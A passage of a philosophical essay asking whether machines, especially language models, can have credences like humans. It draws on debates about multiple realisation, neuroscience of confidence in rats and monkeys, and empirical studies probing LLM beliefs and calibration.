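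One possible cause of human overconfidence would affect almost any system that makes noisy estimates. Suppose a system has to judge whether each drawing in a set comes from Europe, but cannot tell, and randomly gives "Europe" a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7. It picks the answer it considers more likely, so it always reports 70% confidence but is right only half the time. The error does not depend on whether the noise comes from neurons or from a random number generator. If this explains human overconfidence, we have good reason to expect overconfidence in a digital system with similar noise. But people may also be overconfident because they look for reasons to support an answer they have already chosen, or because they want to seem competent. We could expect the same result in a machine only if it had a similar habit or motive.

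Suppose we are 40% sure that noise in people's estimates is the main cause of their overconfidence, and 60% sure that the cause is something peculiar to humans. We might think a certain machine is 90% likely to be overconfident if the first explanation is right, and 30% likely if the second is. Our credence that the machine will be overconfident should then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Finding another 10,000 people overconfident would not change this if both explanations predicted that result equally well, just as finding more green jadeite gives us no evidence about nephrite. An experiment that reduced only the noise in people's estimates could change it, because the explanations predict different results.

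A system trained on human writing might also be overconfident because it copies the confident way people write. Copying would be a good reason to expect overconfident answers, but this similarity to humans would be weak evidence that the system's credences work like ours. Researchers therefore need to test whether any similarity they find in language models persists when the model has no human answers to copy.

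## Whether brains and computers are relevantly different bases for one state

Lewis and Kim accepted that one mental state can have different physical bases and argued about what follows. Since the late 1990s, other philosophers have questioned whether this happens as often as Putnam and Fodor supposed. In the standard examples, they find either that the creatures are not in the same mental state or that their physical bases do not differ in any way that matters. The claim that a machine has the same kind of credence as humans would be false if the machine's state did not match ours, but easier to defend if its physical basis did not differ from ours in any relevant way.

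### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspect that the octopus argument gets its appeal from a mismatch of grain. Humans and octopuses share a state of hunger only if we describe hunger coarsely, as whatever makes an animal look for food. They look for different foods in different ways, but Putnam overlooked these differences while counting the differences between their brains. Bechtel and Mundale think most apparent cases of multiple realisation disappear if we keep to one grain, because a coarse description groups the hungers and groups the brain activity, while a fine one separates both. They published a longer, influential version of the argument in 1999.

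Their evidence comes from how neuroscientists map brains. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he took to be counterparts. More recent researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, mainly to understand human vision. Brain imagers average their results over many people, and these averages would show nothing if each brain did the same job in a different place.

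This is good evidence that mammals' brains have a lot in common, but mammals inherited many of these areas from a common ancestor. As Bickle reports, Lawrence Shapiro later objected that a fair test would look for similar abilities in brains that differ. Averaging can also hide differences. Carrie Figdor points to imaging studies in which a task activates different areas in different people, or in the same person on different attempts. Neuroscientists call it "degeneracy" when different structures can do the same job, and Figdor argues that some cases of degeneracy are multiple realisation.

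Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to living things and accept that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. They note that we could describe the belief that it is about to rain broadly, as a state that makes someone avoid getting wet, or narrowly, as one that makes her look for an umbrella. If a coarse description of credence is enough, then by their own rule we should describe the physical bases coarsely too, perhaps as mechanisms that combine evidence and drive choice. A brain and a chip could both fit that description, so someone can accept their argument against multiple realisation and still believe in digital credences.

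### Shapiro's corkscrews

In "Multiple Realizations" (2000), Shapiro asks when two things count as different realisations of a function. Two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, don't, because the difference in metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. A corkscrew that levers the cork out and a device that forces it out with compressed air are better candidates. Shapiro turns this into a dilemma:

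1. Two supposed realisers of a function either differ in the properties that matter to how they perform it, or they do not.
2. If they do not, they are the same realisation.
3. If they do, they have little in common beyond the function, so few laws hold for both.
4. So either there is no multiple realisation or the kind is of little scientific interest.

He calls the laws that survive "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

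Step 3 is the weakest. Ken Aizawa has drawn attention to cases in which one difference compensates for another. Electrical resistance shows how this works. A wire's resistance is

R = ρL / A

where ρ depends on the material, L is the wire's length and A is the area of its cross-section. If one copper wire is twice as long as another and its cross-section has twice the area, their resistances are exactly equal. Length and thickness both matter to resistance, so the wires differ in relevant ways. Yet both obey Ohm's law, which is far from dull.

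Shapiro could reply that only the ratio L / A matters, and that the wires share it. Someone could say the same about neurons and chips. Suppose a brain averages signals from 100 neurons, each with random noise of 10 units, and a machine averages signals from 25 circuits, each with random noise of 5 units. If the noise is independent, the averages are equally reliable, because 10 / √100 = 5 / √25 = 1. As with temperature, a critic who treats these as one realisation has found a similarity that supports the same-kind claim.

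Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro assumes a "flat" view of realisation, on which the realised property and its realisers belong to the same object. On Gillett's "dimensioned" view, the realisers can be properties of an object's parts. For example, a person can be confident even though none of her neurons is. This view lets defenders of multiple realisability count more differences between parts as different realisations. However, it doesn't help them show that a person and a machine are in the same mental state, which is harder to establish.

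### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), offer a test for multiple realisation. Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of a kind if:

1. As and Bs belong to one kind according to some scientific model or classification, S₁.
2. They belong to different kinds according to another, S₂.
3. The factors that lead S₂ to separate them are among the factors that lead S₁ to group them together.
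4. The differences between them that matter in S₂ are distinct from the variation that S₁ recognises within its own kind.

Conditions 1 and 2 require A and B to be the same but different, and conditions 3 and 4 require them to be "differently the same". Polger and Shapiro treat all four as necessary when judging examples, though they allow that the list may need revision.

Godman, in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, finds the book's example of watches the most helpful. A mechanical watch gets its energy from winding and controls its movement with an escapement. A quartz watch uses a battery and a vibrating crystal. Both are watches, so they meet condition 1, and watchmakers sort them into different types, so they meet condition 2. They meet condition 3 because the parts that distinguish them are the ones that enable each to keep time. They meet condition 4 because their difference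 is not like that between a watch that runs slightly fast and one that runs slightly slow. Corkscrews with handles of different colours fail condition 3 because colour doesn't affect how they remove corks. Corkscrews with slightly different handle lengths meet condition 3 but fail condition 4.

The test is strict because Polger and Shapiro think a difference counts as multiple realisation only if it is a problem for the identity theory. Two crows' wings may differ in their number of feathers, but nobody would infer from this that wings have no common physical nature. Applying the test still takes judgment. In 2012, Shapiro and Polger denied that the camera-like eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realisation, but in the 2016 book they accept that these eyes are one.

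Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, apply the test to hearing. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, which has layers of cells. Birds have no neocortex and use ball-like clusters of cells instead. The neuroscientist Harvey Karten found that the cells in the two structures have similar shapes and connect to one another in nearly the same way. Polger and Shapiro conclude that, if he is right, birds and mammals hear by the same kind of neural mechanism, and the difference between layers and clusters is irrelevant to whether hearing has more than one basis. Weiskopf (2020) compares early vision across species and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that different mechanisms perform the same functions, and that they are distinct even by the criteria that critics of multiple realisability use.

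Karten's evidence could also support the case for digital credences, because it suggests that two brains can look very different and still belong to one kind because of how their parts work together. A chip organised in the same way might belong to that kind too. Polger and Shapiro could reject this inference, because they compare brains by their types of neuron as well as by their connections. They would then need to explain why a cell's type matters to confidence when its position does not.

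### The rewired ferrets

Defenders of multiple realisation often cite an experiment that Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published in 2000. They operated on very young ferrets so that, in one half of the brain, signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. They then trained the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. At first, the lights appeared only where the normal half of the brain could detect them. When a light later appeared on the other side, the ferrets still went to the spout for lights. They stopped after the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets apparently saw with tissue that other ferrets use for hearing.

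Critics object, as Polger explains, that the rewired ferrets see much less well than normal ones and that their auditory cortex develops some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. This resemblance gives us less reason to count the rewired tissue as a different basis for sight, and the remaining differences may only explain why the animals see badly. Shapiro concludes that the differences in their brains "explain nothing more than differences in ferret visual properties".

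Polger and Shapiro also argue that rewired and normal ferrets would have to perform identically to have the same visual capacity. Godman replies that this is too demanding, since psychologists study working memory as one kind of process even though some people have better working memory than others. She is right, because a short-sighted person can still see, and two people can both have credences even if one judges evidence much better. A machine that judged evidence better than we do could also share the state with us. But her reply doesn't show that the ferrets are an example of multiple realisation, because their similar anatomy is still a problem.

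Aizawa thinks the ferrets were a poor example. In an online exchange that followed Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, he pointed out that there was no selection pressure for ferrets to cope with such an operation. He suggests instead the reflex that turns our eyes to keep an image steady when we move our heads. As a child's head grows, the mechanism has to change for the reflex to keep working. Polger and Shapiro replied that they doubt anyone has thought such adjustments prevent reduction, in which case the adjustments do not count as multiple realisation. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta sees this as a possible weakness in their conditions. Living things often preserve a function while their parts change, and she suspects that a test excluding such cases leaves out something important about how living things work.

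The ferret experiment suggests that the location of a piece of cortex matters less than how its cells come to be organised. But both kinds of cortex are made of living neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether silicon could play the same role.

### Whether the function needs living tissue

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that a function can be so demanding that few materials can perform it. Philosophers often imagine replacing brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and conclude that the person would carry on as before. Cao doubts that such chips are possible, because neurons do more than send electrical pulses. They are sensitive to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue, and they interact with astrocytes, cells that help to regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, the molecule that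 supplies cells with energy, also carries signals. A chip would have to match these effects, and the changes a neuron makes to its own future responses, at the necessary speed.

Cao argues that we cannot always change a material and keep its functions. The brain's pinkish-grey colour does nothing for thought, but there may be no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. In that case, a green duplicate of a brain would be impossible.

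Whether this affects credence depends on how much of the brain's activity belongs to the credence role. When cells use ATP they produce adenosine, which builds up while we are awake and makes us sleepy. A machine would need a counterpart to adenosine if the role of a credence included every way in which tiredness affects judgment, but it may not need one if the role covers only how confidence responds to evidence and guides choice. Cao's doubts similarly apply mainly to the whole collection of states and processes that make up "unfettered mental states in the wild". She is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realisation for very specific abilities under restrictive conditions.

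A credence in rain is hard to place on this scale. Its role is easy to summarise, but almost anything can be evidence about rain, from a forecast to a neighbour's wet coat, and the credence can affect choices about clothes, washing or weddings. Cao's doubts therefore count for more against a machine with the full range of human credences than against one that only bets on jars. But a role can cover many topics without requiring many chemicals, so her doubts would count for even more if she could show that connecting evidence this widely depends on the chemistry of living cells.

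One might reply to Cao that credence is computational and that computations can run on any material. Piccinini holds that computation is "medium-independent", meaning that it depends only on differences along some dimension, such as high and low, not on what has them. A mousetrap can have many designs, but it is not medium-independent, because it must catch mice. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, object that Piccinini defines medium independence partly in terms of multiple realisability, so anyone who calls the mind computational in his sense has already assumed that it is multiply realisable. They add that leaving details out of a description of something does not show that those details could have been different. Physicists ignore most facts about a ball when they calculate how it rolls down a slope, but nobody takes this as evidence of multiple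 realisation. We have to look at how brains produce confidence to find out which details of neurons matter to it.

### How neurons could represent probabilities

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed that a population of neurons can encode a whole probability distribution in its activity at one time. Suppose an animal has to judge whether some dots are moving left or right. When they move left, one group of neurons produces 12 electrical pulses, or spikes, on average during a short interval, and another group produces 8. When they move right, the averages are reversed. The counts vary randomly around these averages, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If left and right were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

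odds of left to right = (12 / 8)^(n₁ − n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of spikes from the two groups. Counts of 10 and 10 give even odds. Counts of 12 and 8 give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84.

One attraction of this proposal is that neurons could combine evidence by adding spikes. Suppose two more groups, with the same averages, respond to the moving object's sound, and their counts differ by 2 in favour of left. The total difference is now 6, so the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and the probability has risen to 0.92. Adding the spikes has in effect multiplied the odds from the two sources, as Bayes' rule requires.

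József Fiser, Máté Lengyel and colleagues defend the view that neural activity at any moment represents one possibility, drawn as a sample, and that variation in the activity over time represents the probabilities. On this view, if the pattern for leftward motion occurs in 40 of 50 successive moments, the brain represents leftward motion as 80% likely. The estimate improves with more samples. One piece of evidence is that activity in the visual cortex becomes less variable when an image appears. We would expect this if the image ruled out some possibilities, though other mechanisms could also reduce the variability.

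The two proposals resemble the stored-number and sampling systems that bet on jars, except that here the number would be spread over many cells. They are harder to tell apart than they sound, because the same neural activity can fit both descriptions, depending on what we take it to represent. In 2018, Sabyasachi Shivkumar and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, neurons that sample possible explanations of an image also provide a population code for a simpler feature, such as the angle of a line.

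Neither proposal mentions a property that only living tissue could have. A chip could count pulses or draw samples. But the proposals describe how neurons could represent probabilities. To learn whether an animal uses such information as confidence, experimenters have to compare its neural activity with its choices.

### Confidence in rats and monkeys

Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right for water, depending on which odour was stronger. The task was harder the closer the mixture was to equal. In their 2008 paper, they reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, made while the rats waited to find out whether they had chosen correctly.

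To separate confidence from mere difficulty, they used a model of how confidence should behave. In a simple version, the rat's impression of a mixture is a number x, which equals the true strength of the evidence plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The rat chooses one side if x is above 0 and the other if it is below. Its confidence increases with the distance of x from 0. The average distances for a hard and an easy mixture are:

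| Strength of the evidence | Accuracy | Average distance after correct choices | Average distance after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 (hard)** | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| **1.5 (easy)** | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 |

Confidence should therefore be higher for easier mixtures when the rat is right, but lower when it is wrong. With an easy mixture, only a large error can put the rat's impression on the wrong side of 0, and the impression then rarely lands far past 0. A neuron that responded only to how hard the mixture was would not show this difference between correct choices and errors.

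Kepecs and colleagues found that many neurons matched the pattern. Some fired more when the model predicted low confidence, and others when it predicted high confidence. In another version of the task, the water arrived after a delay and the rats could give up and start again. They were more willing to wait when the model predicted high confidence. In 2014, Armin Lak and colleagues temporarily inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex. The rats chose sides as accurately as before, but their waiting times reflected confidence less well. This is better evidence than the recordings alone that the region helps confidence guide behaviour.

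Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen (2009) studied two monkeys that earned a reward for correctly judging which of two directions a patch of moving dots was drifting in. On a random half of the trials, after the dots had gone, the monkeys could instead choose a smaller but certain reward. They took this option more often when the motion was weak or brief. More importantly, when they declined it, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials without the option. The same model shows why. With evidence of strength 0.5, an animal is right 69% of the time. If it takes the safe option whenever x is within 0.5 of 0, it is right on 76% of the remaining trials. The monkeys seem to have relied on how good their own evidence was on each trial, and not just on how hard the motion was to see.

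Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex. These neurons fired strongly before the monkey chose one direction, weakly before it chose the other, and at a rate in between before it took the safe option. The same neurons appear to have carried information about both the choice and how certain the monkey was of it. This does not show that their activity was the monkey's confidence. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues inactivated this area and found that monkeys judged motion about as well as before, so neurons can reflect a decision without being needed for it.

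### Applying the conditions to confidence

These experiments on the orbitofrontal and parietal cortex involved different species, tasks and moments in the decision, so the two regions could be stages of a single process rather than separate bases for confidence. To show that brains realise confidence in several ways, researchers would have to find different mechanisms that each play the whole role. If one person's brain used sampling to judge motion and a population code to judge sounds, and her confidence affected her choices in the same ways in both cases, she would be a good candidate for multiple realisation. Researchers still dispute the two proposals, so whether brains realise confidence in several ways remains an open question.

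The conditions also apply to a person and an imagined machine whose state tracks evidence and guides choice as human confidence does. Condition 1 requires psychologists to have good reason to put the two states in one kind. If S₂ sorts things only by material, neurons and silicon satisfy condition 2 but fail condition 3, as steel and aluminium do, because being made of silicon does not help make the machine's state a state of confidence.

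A better S₂ would sort systems by how they represent probabilities. If human brains use samples and the machine stores a number, the difference lies in the mechanisms that let each system track evidence, so the pair could satisfy condition 3, as the two watches do. The pair would also satisfy condition 4 only if the difference is not of a kind that psychologists already find among people. A machine that sampled as we do, but with slightly less noise, would be more like a watch that runs a little fast.

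If the machine and the brain used the same procedure, they would not count as multiple realisers, but this would not make the machine's state a schmedence. The claim that the two states are of the same kind needs only something like condition 1, while conditions 2 to 4 determine whether the case counts as multiple realisation. An identity theorist could accept that the machine has credence, as long as she identified credence with a physical kind broad enough to include the relevant mechanism in both.

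Condition 1 is also the condition most vulnerable to criticism. Mark Couch points out that when scientists discover a neural difference, they tend to look for a corresponding psychological difference. They may then split one psychological kind into several, as psychologists have done with memory. Aizawa and Gillett reply that scientists sometimes keep a single kind despite such discoveries, depending on what they need to explain. The case for splitting confidence into separate kinds would be strong if, for example, only sampling led to the caution and overconfidence typical of people.

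### From an animal's choice to a person's proposition

Even if a rat has something like confidence, that state may differ from the one a woman is in when she is 75% sure who directed a film. Alexandre Pouget, Jan Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, and use "certainty" for the many other probabilities a brain may represent. A rat's visual system might represent several possible positions of a light without the rat making any choice. Credence is broader than confidence in this sense, since a person also has credences in claims she would never choose as her answer.

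A neuron that seems to represent a rat's credence of 0.8 that it chose correctly might instead represent the reward the rat expects. If every correct choice earns the same amount of water, the credence rises and falls exactly with the amount of water the rat should expect. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the size of the reward, because the promise of more water should raise the rat's expected reward but not its credence that it smelled the mixture correctly.

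In 2020, Paul Masset and colleagues found that single neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex reflected confidence whether the rats judged smells or sounds. The neurons' activity also predicted how long the rats waited for a reward and how they changed their choices on later trials. A state that responds to different sources of evidence and has several effects is closer to a credence than one that works only for smells. But the rats' choices concerned only things they had just perceived. People can also be confident about the past or about prime numbers, and can work out how confident to be in one claim from their credences in others.

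Stephen Fleming's 2024 review, *Metacognition and Confidence*, tries to connect these lines of research. He distinguishes the uncertainty that sensory and motor systems represent from "propositional confidence", which he takes to be about whether one's own actual or hypothetical decisions are correct. People estimate this using models of the world and of their own minds, so they can misjudge how well they are doing. His account suggests a way to get from perceptual confidence to credence, since someone can ask herself how likely she would be to be right if she answered "Fincher". But it makes a person's confidence depend partly on a model of herself. If every credence required such a model, many animals might not have credences, and a machine that tracked evidence well could also lack them. A rat or a machine could still have a credence about the world, without any view about its own reliability,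 if a self-model is needed only to judge one's own answers.

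## Whether language models have states that do the work of credences

Even if a digital system could have the same kind of credence as humans, we would need evidence that any existing system does. Language models are the obvious candidates, since they give percentages when asked and cope with many tasks that seem to require judgment. Keeling and Street consider what would count as evidence, and begin by setting aside the models' own reports. When a person says she is 75% sure, we assume her confidence helps explain why she says it. But language models are trained to continue text as people would, and people often write such reports, so a model might produce them even if it had no confidence to report. Keeling and Street allow that reports could be evidence in the right circumstances, though nobody yet knows much about what those are.

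### Inferring credences from what models can do

They find an inference to the best explanation more promising. In such an inference, one accepts a claim because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. Suppose a model moves around a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", gets a short reply after each move, and can then describe the layout. The argument would be:

1. The model can find its way around the building and describe it.
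2. The best explanation is that the model has internal states that are degrees of confidence about the layout.
3. So the model probably has credences.

Keeling and Street accept that credences could explain this ability, but they doubt that credences are the best explanation. The model may instead have learned statistical patterns in language, such as how descriptions of routes usually continue, so they call the evidence for credences inconclusive.

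The rival explanation also needs more detail. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's early training, which rewarded it for predicting tokens, that it only predicts tokens. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this training with evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but people track the truth about many things because it helps them survive. A model might similarly track facts about a building because this helps it predict the next reply.

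Step 2 is also weak because it mentions degrees of belief. A definite map of the doors and walls would explain the model's success just as well. Credences would explain more only if some replies were unreliable and the model took this into account, for example by checking a door that a careless guide had mentioned but not one the model had already used.

### Reading truth from internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a statement. They can do this with a probe, a separate and usually much simpler program that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether the statement is true. One simple kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total is above zero. Researchers set the weights using statements they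 already know to be true or false, then test the probe on new ones.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that used a language model's internal activations to distinguish true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann then added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes may have detected something that only correlated with truth in the original statements, such as whether the words often occur together. Adding "not" to the sentence about Paris makes it false, but it still contains the associated words "Paris", "capital" and "France".

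Even if a probe handled negation, we still wouldn't know what kind of state it had detected. Keeling and Street point out that the state need not be anything like a belief. If a model had stronger desires about the true statements than the false ones, a probe could predict truth from the strength of those desires. The state also need not be graded. A probe might output 0.8 because it imperfectly detects a definite "true" label, in which case the 0.8 would describe the probe's reliability, not the model's confidence.

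Internal activity can also carry information that doesn't affect behaviour. A tree's rings record past rainfall, but they don't affect when it drops its leaves. Millière and Buckner therefore treat decoding as merely correlational. To show that a model relies on some information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

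### Conditions for something like a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation in a language model to count as belief-like. A representation can satisfy each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: it mostly matches the truth on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability, extends to combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
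3. Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and plants.
4. Use: the model relies on it, in a way appropriate to belief, when producing its output.

A credence is accurate to the extent that it scores well under a rule that rewards honest reports of probability. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a person who reports a probability of x for a claim is paid 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 can expect 0.84 if they report 0.8, but only 0.80 if they report 1. Economists can use this rule to get people to report their credences honestly. But a model can't receive the payment and may have no use for it, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking at internal states instead.

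Requiring accuracy and uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. A woman whom everyone has deceived still has credences, even if they are inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that philosophers might prefer to require only reasonable beliefs, but accuracy is easier to test and better explains a model's success. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, and there is some evidence that models do not always meet it. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activations separating true statements from false ones could differ between positive and negated statements about cities. This makes probing harder, but it does not show that the states have different roles, since a person's confidence may also involve different neurons on different days.

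Coherence and use have more to do with the role of a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine researchers altering a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they resemble those for a false statement, after which the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain. This result would be better evidence that the state plays this role than a changed answer to a true-or-false question, because the state would also be guiding the model's advice.

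The four conditions concern a model at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a condition about how its beliefs should change, partly because they think the methods for studying this are still immature. But responding to evidence is an essential part of a credence's role, and a state could meet all four conditions without doing so.

### Why an output probability is not yet a credence

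Many researchers measure a model's confidence from its output probabilities, which are easy to obtain. But these probabilities are assigned to tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. After "The flat-earther insisted that the Earth is", a model may give a high probability to "flat" because such sentences usually continue that way. This is little evidence that the model is confident that the Earth is flat.

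Keeling and Street therefore look for a bridge principle, a rule that connects output probabilities to credences. Let s be a prompt that asks whether a proposition X is true, and let p(t | s) be the probability of token t after that prompt. Let A be the sum of p(t | s) for all tokens that mean "yes", and D the same sum for all tokens that mean "no". They consider three principles for the credence cr(X):

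- Simple: cr(X) = p(Yes | s)
- Additive: cr(X) = A
- Normalised: cr(X) = A / (A + D)

Suppose the prompt is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.15 to "No", 0.10 to "probably" and 0.05 to "triangle". The simple principle gives a credence of 0.60, the additive principle gives 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, and the normalised principle gives 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82.

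The simple principle leaves out "yes" for no good reason. The additive principle corrects this, but it implies a credence of 0.70 that Fincher directed the film and 0.15 that he did not, which add up to only 0.85. The normalised principle makes them add up to 1 by leaving out every token that means neither "yes" nor "no". It makes sense to leave out "triangle", but "probably" expresses an attitude to the question, as "yes" and "no" do. If a model gave all its probability to "probably", the normalised principle would require dividing 0 by 0, although the answer seems to express a fairly high credence.

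One could count "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "probably" as, say, 0.7. In the example this gives (0.70 + 0.07) / 0.95, or about 0.81. But the calculation mixes how likely the model is to produce a word with how much confidence the word expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two. It also treats every "yes" as complete certainty, though people often say "yes" when they are only fairly sure.

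A model may also respond with different probabilities to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the questions mean the same thing. If a principle relies on one wording, the choice of that wording is arbitrary. Researchers could combine the results from many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think that the combined figure tracks a credence.

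These objections refute the idea that a credence equals some simple function of output probabilities, but output probabilities can still be evidence of a model's credences. Similarly, a doctor can learn from a thermometer that a patient probably has an infection without being able to calculate the number of bacteria from the temperature.

The user's settings also affect the figures. Before applying the softmax formula, the program divides every score by a number T, called the temperature:

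pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. The rule for picking tokens also affects how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model would name Fincher in 40% of trials, Sofia Coppola in 35% and Quentin Tarantino in 25%, and that each name is one token. In top-p sampling, the program chooses from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.3, the model names Fincher every time and appears to be certain.

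Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by setting p to 1 and T to its value in training, which is typically also 1. Even then, they say, we lack an account of why the frequency of an answer should reflect a credence.

More recent results make T = 1 look less natural. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) adjusted T until GPT-4o's probabilities best matched its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the best value was 4.1. With two options, a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 falls to about 0.75 at T = 4.1. A defender of T = 1 can reply that the model's credence really was 0.99 and that the model was overconfident. But the rescaled probabilities also predicted the model's later choices better than the raw ones did, which counts in their favour because credences are supposed to explain choices. The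 dispute matters less to someone who, like Stefánsson, thinks that comparisons are basic, because rescaling does not change which of two answers has more support.

### Coherence in models and people

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, a person's credence in rain should equal her credence in rain with wind plus her credence in rain without wind. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested whether language models' probability judgments satisfied identities like this one. The judgments were often incoherent, with systematic errors similar to people's.

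People often fail such tests. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student. About 85% of participants judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. People's answers also depend on wording. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group how likely a death was to be due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

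Such errors can arise even if the underlying process is orderly. In Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's account of human caution, people imagine a few cases and then move their estimates towards the middle. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.4, and rain with wind and rain without wind each have a probability of 0.2. A woman who imagines five cases, then adds one to the count for and one to the count against, will on average give rain a probability of (5 × 0.4 + 1) / 7, or about 0.43. She will give rain with wind and rain without wind about 0.29 each, which add up to 0.57. Her answers are inconsistent only because of the adjustment, since the cases she imagines are coherent.

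As with people, incoherent answers alone do not show that a model lacks credences. Whether it has them depends on how large the inconsistencies are and whether one state still explains most of the answers. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number inferred from some of a capable model's answers predicted others well, which is some evidence for such a state.

The 2026 experiments by Kumaran and colleagues are less encouraging. They gave four models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, the same questions and measured confidence in two ways. One was the rescaled output probability of the chosen answer. For the other, they showed the model its answer in a separate run and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one,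 so if both measured the same credence, at least one measured it poorly.

Wording also had a large effect on Gemma's behaviour in these experiments. When the instructions told it to decline a question if its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the instructions. With 13 of them, Gemma declined over 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's confidence may have stayed the same while its response to the instructions changed, as can happen when a person misunderstands a form. But the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest rate, so Gemma's results on this task come from a prompt selected because it worked.

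### Changing confidence with evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tests how GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o respond to evidence. It gives the models questions on science, trivia and arithmetic, usually with a passage as evidence, and compares the results with three Bayesian conditions. Let P(H) be the model's confidence in a hypothesis H without the passage, and P(H | E) its confidence with the passage E. P(H | E) should be higher than P(H) if E supports H, lower if E counts against H, and the same if E is irrelevant.

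GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, using the confidence it reported in words, were:

| Passage | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.925 | 73% |
| **Supports the right answer** | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| **Reaches the right answer by luck or guesswork** | 0.902 | 88% |
| **Conflicts with the right answer** | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| **Is about something else** | 0.861 | 70% |

GPT-4o's confidence rose with good evidence, as it should, but irrelevant passages lowered it even more than conflicting ones did. GPT-3.5-turbo had more serious trouble with arithmetic. When the passage conflicted with the correct working, its average confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

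These figures look worse than they are, because they record the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and the evidence may change that answer. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a model reads that animal cells use chloroplasts to convert food into energy, and answers "chloroplasts" instead of the correct "mitochondria", with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidence in mitochondria may have fallen sharply, as Bayes' rule requires of anyone who trusts the passage. To find out, researchers have to measure the model's confidence in the same proposition before and after it sees the evidence. Both models are also old now, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

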